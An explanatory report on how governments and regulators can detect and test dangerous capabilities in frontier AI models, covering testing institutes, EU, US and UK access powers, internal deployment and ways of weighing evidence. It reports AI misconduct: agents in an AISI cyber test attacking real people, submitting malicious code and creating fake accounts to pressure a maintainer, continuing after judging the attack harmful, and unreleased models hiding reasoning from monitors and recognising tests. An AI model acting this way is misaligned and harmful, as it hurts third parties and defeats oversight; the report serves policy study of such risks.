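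The British government had its own evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before the launch. AISI tested the model on 10–13 November, and OpenAI launched it with its Critical rating about a week later. The public got AISI's evidence on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had warned before the release that it could not rule out the Critical level. AISI did not discover a danger that OpenAI had missed in either case, but it did give governments a measurement that OpenAI had not made, on a network that OpenAI had not designed.

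But OpenAI could have refused to supply the model, so AISI's result was not a fully independent signal.

### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test (AISI, *Incident Report*). Agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by agents using Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found such actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

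The agents were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did, and had switched off cyber safeguards. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted.

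Part of the cause was a mistake by the testers, as in OpenAI's test that month. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed that they didn't need to tell the models not to deceive people.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated for AISI whether this belief explained the attack. They edited the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking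 would hurt anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test, but it kept attacking. With 16 edits, it attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would do harm.

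The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task. But they didn't have the details of its training needed to explain why it reasoned this way.

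Most of this concerns what the model tends to do, which is separate from what it is able to do. Tests of either can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. It may behave better than it would in real use, hold back and appear weaker, or act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real. The newer Anthropic models in the investigation attacked less, but they also reasoned more often that someone might be testing their behaviour. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

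It is difficult to disguise a test from a model. In April, AISI reported that an agent in a sealed environment on its research platform had worked out the institute's name, a staff member's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures. A regulator can make tests more realistic, vary them and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but it can't assume that a model has been fooled. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Recognition casts doubt mainly on failures when the test is of capability, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

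### Models that anyone can test

A government testing institute can test an open-weight model without asking the provider.

In September 2025 CAISI published the results of its own tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them.

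DeepSeek could not have stopped the evaluation or negotiated over what CAISI published. But CAISI isn't necessarily neutral. The US commerce secretary presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, and a government that wants its own companies to win has an incentive to emphasise a rival's weaknesses. Other testers can, however, download the same models and repeat the work.

AISI has since tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the larger gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it was worse at hacking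 than the leading closed American models.

These tests come too late to warn about the strongest closed models, but they give a regulator's staff practice with every method of elicitation.

### What access a government can get

The EU has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested don't show whether the provider is obeying the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then demand access to the model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

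Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code, but it left many details open to dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, settles many of them. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the test. The provider may also have to switch off logs of what the testers do, so that it can't learn their questions.

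The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, though such contracts don't automatically disqualify them. This requirement could complicate appointments, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. Providers can object to an expert, but an objection doesn't by itself stop the appointment.

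These powers are only four months old. They are also a slow way to find an unexpected capability, because the AI Office must have a reason, consult the Board and set a deadline, which the provider can ask to extend. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, so the powers have a much stronger legal basis after a release.

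In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark and for voluntary access to models for up to 30 days. A classified test is hard for providers to train towards, but outsiders can't check whether it is any good, and the AI Office or a state regulator may never see the results. Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it is far too little time to build a new test like Zero Energy.

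Britain relies on agreements with individual companies. AISI has described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and signed or expanded partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. This approach has given AISI earlier access than the AI Office's legal powers clearly guarantee, and access can begin as soon as both sides agree. But a company can decline without breaking any law.

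| | Can the provider refuse? | What testers can get | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Not without risking a fine | Up to employee-level access, including weights | The Commission sets a deadline for providing access |
| US federal government | Yes | What the provider offers, with a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days |
| UK's AISI | Yes | What the provider agrees to | By agreement |

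### Anthropic's refusal in September

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it, and the American government had reportedly asked for first access. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) describes fears in Britain that only the American government would now review frontier models. The reported American request would be enough to explain the refusal, though the refusal also came about five weeks after AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during its test.

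AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic on its investigation of Mythos 5, published on 23 October. The investigation also covered several newer Anthropic models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The investigators could read the models' full reasoning and had the cyber filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't arrange. Anthropic analysed the same transcripts and published its own account, also on 23 October.

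Testing a model after its release is much less useful for early warning than testing it beforehand, and it is unclear whether Anthropic now gives AISI its models before release. The Zero Energy results of 1 December include only OpenAI's models. AISI said it expects to test other companies' frontier models in future but gave no date. As of early December, AISI has recent pre-release access to OpenAI's best public model and has announced nothing equivalent for Anthropic's.

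If the American government can get first access by asking, the value of a British agreement depends on that government's attitude to it. A provider would find an AI Office demand harder to ignore because it wants to sell in Europe, but it could still delay its European release.

### Whether the tests are worth the cost

The computing for a test is often cheap. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would have cost less than $7,000. The larger expense was five months of work by people who could design a secure company network and understand how a model might break it. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about 2.6-fold in five months, so a test that is hard enough when work begins may be too easy by the time it is ready. Some evaluations are also becoming expensive to run. AISI notes that some now need hundreds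 of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave less time to run them.

Giving a regulator access to models also creates risks. The July incident came from a public institute trying to make people safer, and it happened because the test was realistic enough to include internet access. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default and has tightened its security and monitoring. A regulator that holds a model's weights would also be a target for spies, so testing the model on the provider's computers would usually be safer. The provider might then watch the test, so the European power to switch off logging is valuable.

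Some repetition of tests across governments is useful, as the difference between Irregular's and AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra shows, though companies reasonably complain about repeating the same work. A second institute learns something about how far the first result applies if it builds a different network, but it learns little from asking the same multiple-choice questions. Institutes can share the setup costs through joint tests like the one of Kimi K3, and each can keep some tasks to itself.

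Keeping tests secret also helps because providers may train towards any published test, deliberately or not. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The gap may be partly because the model had memorised older flaws from its training data and partly because the new flaws are harder. A regulator that looked only at the first score would overestimate the model's ability to exploit new flaws.

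Government tests are therefore most worth their cost where public evidence is weakest, which means testing models without safeguards, on private tasks and with large budgets, in fields where a mistake would do great harm. Officials have much less reason to repeat a coding benchmark that Epoch AI already runs. Testing also has to continue after release. AISI recommended in 2024 that testers retest a model when its provider updates it or adds tools, and when outsiders discover better ways to use the model.

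## What can a regulator see of a model that has not been released?

Providers often use a new model inside the company for weeks or months before they sell it, and they never sell some models. During this internal deployment, most of the people who might otherwise notice what the model can do have no access to it. Epoch AI can't run the model to score it, outside researchers can't probe it, and no routing service handles its requests. The provider keeps the only logs, and a government testing institute usually needs the provider's invitation to test the model. Outsiders may still learn something from an accident, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents, some of them using an unreleased model, broke into its servers.

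The internal version may also be the more dangerous one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research. Employees can also give a model powers that no customer could, such as changing experimental code or starting a training run.

### Who knew about Claude Mythos, and when

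The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that took over AISI's small practice network. During training, Anthropic saw signs of unusually strong abilities, and for the first time it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The public announcement came six weeks later.

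| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 26 March | *Fortune* reports on a leaked draft announcement, and Anthropic confirms that it is testing the model |
| 29 March | Axios reports that Anthropic is privately warning senior US officials |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected partners |
| 13 April | AISI publishes its test results |
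| 6 May | The AI Office's director says talks with Anthropic have not produced access |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts exports of Anthropic's strongest models |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restriction |
| 10 September | News outlets report that ENISA is testing Mythos 5, a later model |

Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who searched for them, because its publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, describes a draft blog post that two security researchers had separately found among them. The draft named a new model, said that its training was complete, and called it "currently far ahead of any other AI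 model in cyber capabilities". It also set out a plan to give the model to defenders first. Anthropic confirmed that some customers were already testing it.

A regulator that read *Fortune* therefore had twelve days' warning before the announcement. But the leaked text was the company's own description of the model, and the article quoted no scores or examples that an outsider could check. The article gave a regulator reason to call Anthropic, but not enough evidence to establish what the model could do.

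American officials may have known about Mythos before the leak. Three days after it, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The article doesn't say when the warnings began. A company official later told Bloomberg that Anthropic had briefed senior officials, including staff at CISA and CAISI, before the limited release, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Those officials learned little from the leak if the briefings began before 26 March, but if they began in the three days after it, the leak, which was caused by a mistake with a website setting, may have hastened them.

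In either case, the officials heard about the model from Anthropic, but that didn't mean they could test it. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA, which helps protect banks and power plants, still couldn't use the model, although CAISI was reportedly testing it. On the day of the announcement, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve urged Wall Street leaders to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems. Ten days later, several banks were testing it, but the Treasury was still trying to get access.

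Britain could check Anthropic's claims for itself. AISI published its results on the Monday after the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AISI found that Mythos was a significant leap over earlier models but couldn't say whether it could break into well-defended systems. The date AISI got the model isn't public, but it was probably before the launch, because the system card says that unnamed government organisations tested the model for Anthropic's risk assessment.

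Most European authorities had to rely on news reports. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The talks had given the BSI some understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it.

By mid-May, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, but its spokesperson avoided saying whether it had requested access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that her office's analysis showed "significant capabilities", LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The office didn't have the model, so its analysis must have depended on what Anthropic and the organisations with access had disclosed.

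Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco for 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

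Less than two weeks later, the American government intervened. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by shutting off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the preview version, but that ENISA lost the access it was expecting.

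The restriction lasted 18 days, so it explains only a small part of ENISA's wait. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July, the day after the restriction ended, the Commission said the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA got access about ten weeks later. The terms probably caused part of the delay, since ENISA had said when the offer became public that the two sides were still negotiating them. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, they had yet to settle how much access Anthropic itself would have to EU systems.

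By September, ENISA had access to Mythos 5 but not to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA advises on cybersecurity and cannot require Anthropic to change anything, a power that belongs to the AI Office.

| Public body | How it first heard, as far as the record shows | Could it check? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior US officials, CISA and CAISI | Private briefings from Anthropic, under way by 29 March | CAISI reportedly could by 21 April; CISA could not |
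| UK's AISI | Directly from Anthropic, probably before 7 April | Yes |
| Germany's BSI | News from 26 March, or talks with Anthropic by mid-April | Not by mid-April |
| European Commission and AI Office | News from 26 March, then meetings with Anthropic | Not by July |
| ENISA | News from 26 March, then Anthropic's offer | By 10 September, with a later model |

Every organization that tested Mythos did so because Anthropic allowed it. The leak was the only warning Anthropic didn't choose to give, and a company can prevent a similar leak by changing a setting.

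### Signs that reach the outside

Data centres are the most visible sign that a company may be training a stronger model. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites, which makes it fairly easy to track (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). A regulator can watch a site being built and use its power supply to estimate a loose upper limit on the size of a training run, but not to judge how capable the resulting model is. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, if a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a company could train an equally good one a year from now, in the same time, with somewhere between 1,700 and 33,000 chips, and a regulator watching only for new giant data centres could miss it.

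Hiring is weaker evidence. A company that advertises for virologists may be building a model that is good at virology, testing whether it already has one, or designing filters to block dangerous questions. A regulator may learn more from the movements of well-known researchers. Barnett argues that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. A regulator might notice a new project inside a company in the same way, but it would not learn whether the project had worked.

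Trials with partners let people outside the provider use an unreleased model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 named companies and about 40 other organisations, which could test it on their own software. Some regulators could therefore learn about a model without relying on the provider. A banking supervisor, for example, could ask the banks it oversees what Mythos had found in their systems, and the answers would be based on real code. However, trials usually start only shortly before a release, and they may never start for a model that the company does not plan to release.

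Research results can reveal a stronger model before its release. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, made with an unreleased research version of Claude. Other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so it is far better evidence than a press release that the company has a model of at least that ability. It doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, how much the mathematician helped, or whether the model can hack. But Sioli told the European Parliament that Mythos's sharp improvement at hacking was linked to large gains in its other abilities, so a startling result in mathematics is a good reason to ask for the same model's cyber results. A regulator can't rely on seeing such results, because a company could solve a famous problem and choose not to publish the solution.

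### What staff say about models held back

The report of the Riemann proof comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies described models far more powerful than those on sale. They said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

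Some staff thought the problems had a technical solution, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the limits on what a regulator can see permanent instead of lasting a few months.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

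Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and their agreement makes it unlikely that the story was invented. But they spoke anonymously, worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones, and the article gives no test results. A regulator can learn from it that both companies have something worth asking about, but not which model is involved, how capable it is, or whether "impossible to control" describes behavior seen once or in every test.

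Companies sometimes disclose more themselves, as OpenAI did when it warned about Astra. In August Anthropic published a risk report on an internal model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Even a provider's own test results, then, may not show a regulator how fast its internal models are improving.

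### California's summaries of internal risk

SB 53 is meant to make this kind of disclosure routine. It requires large providers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A summary can show that a company has examined the risk and put its conclusion on record, and the company may later have to defend that conclusion. But the office can't confirm from the summary that the conclusion is right, because the law doesn't require companies to provide the test data behind it and gives the office no technical means of checking.

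Kwon and Casper also point out that the law requires providers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define "extensively". The word presumably covers a thousand engineers relying on a model every day and not ten trying it for a week, but the company decides about the cases in between.

The summaries may also arrive too late. Suppose a provider files every 91 days, and the date when it starts using a new model has nothing to do with the filing schedule. Mythos spent 42 days in internal use before the announcement. The chance that a filing date would fall within those 42 days is

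42 / 91 ≈ 46%

So more often than not, the public would hear about such a model before the next summary was due. The schedule works much better for a model like Model 2, which a company uses for months without releasing. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below SB 53's computing threshold, so companies may not have to include some powerful internal models in their summaries.

The summaries are confidential, so nobody outside the state government and the companies knows what they have contained so far. On 28 April the Office of Emergency Services circulated a bulletin, Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), that described the model using Anthropic's public statements and an account by Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The office had cleared the bulletin for unrestricted sharing and would have had to leave out anything confidential, so the bulletin doesn't show whether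 the office had learned anything from SB 53.

### Do regulators need the answer before they can ask?

Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment creates a circular problem for regulators. A regulator normally establishes that a company's activity falls under the law, then demands information, judges whether the company is complying, and enforces the rules. To establish that the law covers an internal model, the regulator needs to know how much computing went into training, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But it can't demand that information until it has established that the law applies.

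Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could use a very capable model internally for years, and the department might find out only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

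The argument is weaker for well-known companies. Regulators don't need a secret source to know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models. As Kwon and Casper read it, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. A small company that trained a powerful model and sold nothing could still escape notice, though training such a model currently takes a lot of money and computing power.

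It is harder for a regulator to know which models a registered company has. Registration doesn't reveal this, and neither do most of the documents the EU requires. The AI Office gets no detailed Model Report on a purely internal model, only the company's general safety framework and a report of any serious incident.

The AI Act itself may reach further than this suggests. It counts supplying an AI system "for own use" as putting it into service, and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as on the market. According to The Decoder's summary, the Commission's guidelines also treat a model used internally as on the market if a product or service offered in the EU can't do without it, or if its use has consequences for the rights of people there. But the Act excludes research and development before a release, and the boundary between that and internal use is still untested.

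Anthropic's staff, for example, use Model 2 for coding, and Anthropic sells products in Europe. If Model 2 writes much of the code for those products, the AI Office could say that the model is essential to them. Anthropic could answer that another model would have done the same job, or that the work is research. To win the argument, the AI Office would need detailed records of how staff use Model 2, so it would again face the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

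A regulator can sometimes learn what to ask from a small piece of outside evidence. In October, the AI Office knew to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped models because the companies had already disclosed some cases. Anthropic's mention of Model 2 likewise lets the office ask about that model by name. Such evidence is least likely to exist for a model that has caused no accident, produced no famous proof and worried nobody enough to talk.

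Companies also change internal models without releasing a new version. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses an internal model in January, then adjusts it every day through February by training it on the company's code and connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it does not have to tell anyone before the next scheduled summary.

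### Inspectors on site and interviews with staff

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI. They set out several options without choosing one, including regular access for inspectors and records, which a regulator could audit, of every change to a model.

A resident inspector at an AI company could keep a current list of the models that staff use, read test results as they come in, and attend the meeting where the company decides whether to give a model to more employees. An inspector at Anthropic could have known about Mythos by 24 February, a month before the leak. An inspector who left after the 24-hour review would have missed the company's most worrying observations, which came only during the monitored internal use that followed, according to the Institute for Security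 and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Companies would object that inspectors could leak trade secrets, such as training methods that were expensive to develop. Bank, nuclear and drug regulators already handle such secrets under confidentiality rules, so this objection supports strict rules more than it supports keeping inspectors out. Security is a more serious worry, because an internal model may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and every extra person with access is another target for a foreign intelligence service. An inspector could do most of the job without access to the model's weights, by reading results and watching tests on the company's own machines.

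Inspectors would also be hard to find. In autumn 2025 the AI Office was struggling to hire because its pay scales were rigid and recruitment took months, according to The Decoder. Anyone able to judge a frontier model's test results could earn far more at an AI company.

A model also differs from a power plant in that it has no gauge for capability. A reactor has gauges for temperature and pressure, and an inspector knows which readings are dangerous. An inspector who read Anthropic's concrete test scores in August might have concluded that little had changed, because the tests could no longer register improvement. To do better, the inspector would need the authority to order new tests and colleagues able to design them.

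Regular interviews with staff would be cheaper. Barnett suggests them for checking that researchers are obeying an international limit on AI research, but a regulator could adapt the idea. Each quarter it might pick twenty employees at random, interview them separately and ask them all the same questions: what is the strongest model you have used this month, what do you use it for, and what can it do that the public version can't? A company could hardly hide a model that its staff used heavily, since all twenty would have to leave it out of their answers. Answering a compulsory question is also less risky for an employee than deciding alone to become a whistleblower.

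Interviews would be more useful for finding out that a model exists than for measuring its capabilities. An engineer who uses a model to write code all day may not know whether it could help someone grow a virus. Companies might prepare staff for the questions, or restrict their most sensitive models to a small team that a random sample would usually miss. If 20 people in a company of 2,000 knew about a model, a random sample of 20 would have only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The regulator would do better to interview everyone who runs large training jobs, but it would need the company's records to identify them.

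Interviews work because people do the research and know what they have done. Barnett also warns that as AI systems take over more of this work, fewer employees will be able to describe how the newest model was developed, and the regulator may have to examine the AI systems' logs instead.

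## How should weak signals be combined, and when do they justify action?

Outside evidence that a model is dangerous will usually consist of hints, and rarely of proof. A regulator might get a surprising test score one week and an anonymous tip the next, and each could have an innocent explanation. It can use probability theory to combine such hints, but the result can be badly wrong if two of them come from the same source.

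### How evidence adds up

Suppose that 2% of models of a certain kind can break into well-defended networks. A warning sign, such as an unexpectedly high score on a hacking test, appears for 60% of the models that have this capability and 10% of those that don't. The sign is six times as likely when the capability is present. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 have the capability and 12 of those show the sign, while 980 lack it and 98 of those show the sign. Only 12 of the 110 models with the sign, or about 11%, have the capability.

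A second sign, such as a tip from an employee, might be five times as likely when the capability is present (50%) as when it is absent (10%). If this sign is independent of the first, it would appear for 6 of the 12 dangerous models and about 10 of the 98 harmless ones. A model with both signs would then have about a 38% chance of being dangerous.

Odds make the calculation quicker. The starting odds are 2 to 98, and each independent signal multiplies them:

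(2 / 98) × 6 × 5 ≈ 0.61

0.61 / (1 + 0.61) ≈ 38%

If the second signal is a news story about the same test score, it would have appeared whether or not the model was dangerous. The regulator should then multiply the odds by 1 instead of 5, which leaves the estimate near 11%. Other signals are partly independent. An employee who had heard about the score might be more willing to send a tip, so the tip might be only 1.5 times as likely if the capability is real as if it isn't. That would raise the estimate to about 16%.

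Nobody knows these ratios exactly. If the second signal's ratio could be from 3 to 8, the final estimate could be from 27% to 49%. A regulator can improve its guesses by keeping a record of past signals and checking which turned out to be right.

The probability assigned before any signal arrives matters as much as the signals. If a rival's model already has the capability, the chance that the next company's model has it may start at 30%, and the same test score would raise it to 72%.

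### When several channels miss the same thing

Suppose a regulator has three detection channels and each catches 40% of dangerous capabilities. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

If a regulator has two channels that each catch 40% of cases and both miss the same ones, it still misses 60%, as it would with one channel. Adding a third 40% channel that misses those same cases would not help, but adding one that catches only 25% would cut the misses to 45% if its failures were independent of the others'.

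The same applies when channels report nothing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and three channels that never raise false alarms report nothing. If the channels are independent, the chance falls to about 5%. If they fail together, it falls only to 13%, which is less than half the drop that a regulator assuming independence would expect.

Signals about AI can fail together for several reasons. Two testers who use the same public benchmark will both overrate a model that has memorised the answers. If they also stop the model at the same token limit, they may both underrate what it can do with more. A provider's filter can block both outside virologists and ordinary users. A model that recognises tests could underperform on all of them. The largest shared cause of failure is probably internal deployment, which cuts off most outside channels.

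False alarms can also share a cause. News of one accident can raise incident counts, complaints and press coverage at the same time, even though no model has changed.

The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 shows how one signal can look like several. Anthropic described the model on 7 April, and AISI published its own tests on 13 April. Two days later, two British ministers wrote to business leaders about the threat (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). The ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models, as the law firm Wiggin noted in a summary for clients. An official might count four signals here, but only Anthropic's announcement and AISI's tests contained evidence. Even those two were not fully independent, because Anthropic supplied the model that AISI tested.

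Before adding a signal to the total, an analyst should ask who ran the model, who wrote the questions, and whether the signal would have appeared without the earlier ones.

### How testing effort changes the delay

More testing also shortens the time before anyone notices a capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically, placing danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assuming that each test targets one level. The model also assumes that a test can miss a danger but cannot give a false alarm, so the regulator's estimate, which is the highest level any test has detected, can be too low but never too high.

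If the testing effort is the same at every level, the chance that tests have revealed that a model is past the danger threshold is

1 − e^(−k(y − y*))

where y is the model's true level, y* is the threshold and k is the rate of detection. Suppose AI gets more dangerous by one level per time step. One step after a model crosses the threshold, a regulator with a k of 2 has an 86% chance of having noticed, and one with a k of 0.5 has a 39% chance.

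Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and compared strong testing with testing a quarter as intense. These rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

| Scenario | Strong testing | Weak testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same effort at every level | Average delay of 0.5 steps; almost never misses the crossing | Average delay of 1.5 steps; misses it almost 10% of the time |
| Effort collapses above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps; misses about 10% | 1.27 steps; misses 40% |
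| Effort collapses before the threshold, which is now higher | Misses more than 80% | Misses more than 80% |

The average delays exclude crossings that the tests never detect, so weak testing seems to get faster in the second row even though it has become much worse.

The steps have no fixed length in months. If one step were a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete, the delay at METR's latest pace would be just under two months with strong testing and almost five and a half months with weak testing. With weak testing, open-weight models might have caught up by the time the regulator noticed the capability.

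Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a testing budget between tests just beyond what current models can do and much harder ones. A regulator that runs only the easier tests falls behind if progress speeds up. One that runs only the harder tests sees no trend and may cut its budget shortly before a model crosses the threshold. They also warn that officials may dismiss a correct early result as a false alarm and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal, in which case detecting the capability quickly doesn't help.

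The paper uses illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to real tests, because a real test's sensitivity is hard to estimate. Danger also doesn't lie on one scale, since an AI system can be excellent at hacking and poor at virology. The most serious limitation for a regulator is that the paper's model has no false alarms, so it can show the benefits of testing but not how strong a signal should be before anyone acts on it.

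### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worth making if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the capability is real, L is the loss that the response would then prevent, and C is what the response costs. Say an evaluation costs €1 million and would prevent €100 million of damage if the model is dangerous. It is worth doing at any probability above 1%. Keeping the model off the market might cost €1 billion and prevent €5 billion, so the probability would need to be above 20%. (All four figures are invented.) At 11%, the regulator should evaluate the model but leave it on sale, and at 38% it should restrict it. A regulator that mistook an echo for a second signal would therefore restrict a model on evidence that justified only a test.

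The EU's AI Act provides responses of increasing severity, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as designed to escalate in sequence. The Act attaches no probabilities to them, so the last column here is only a suggestion:

| Response | What the AI Office can get or do | Evidence that might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal inquiry | Whatever the provider chooses to explain | One weak signal, such as a tip |
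| Information request (Article 91) | Technical documentation, Model Reports and other compliance records | A signal traced to its source, or none if the request is routine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Its own tests of the model | Unsatisfactory answers, or a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Orders to comply or to reduce the risk | A test result that others can repeat, or a clear breach |
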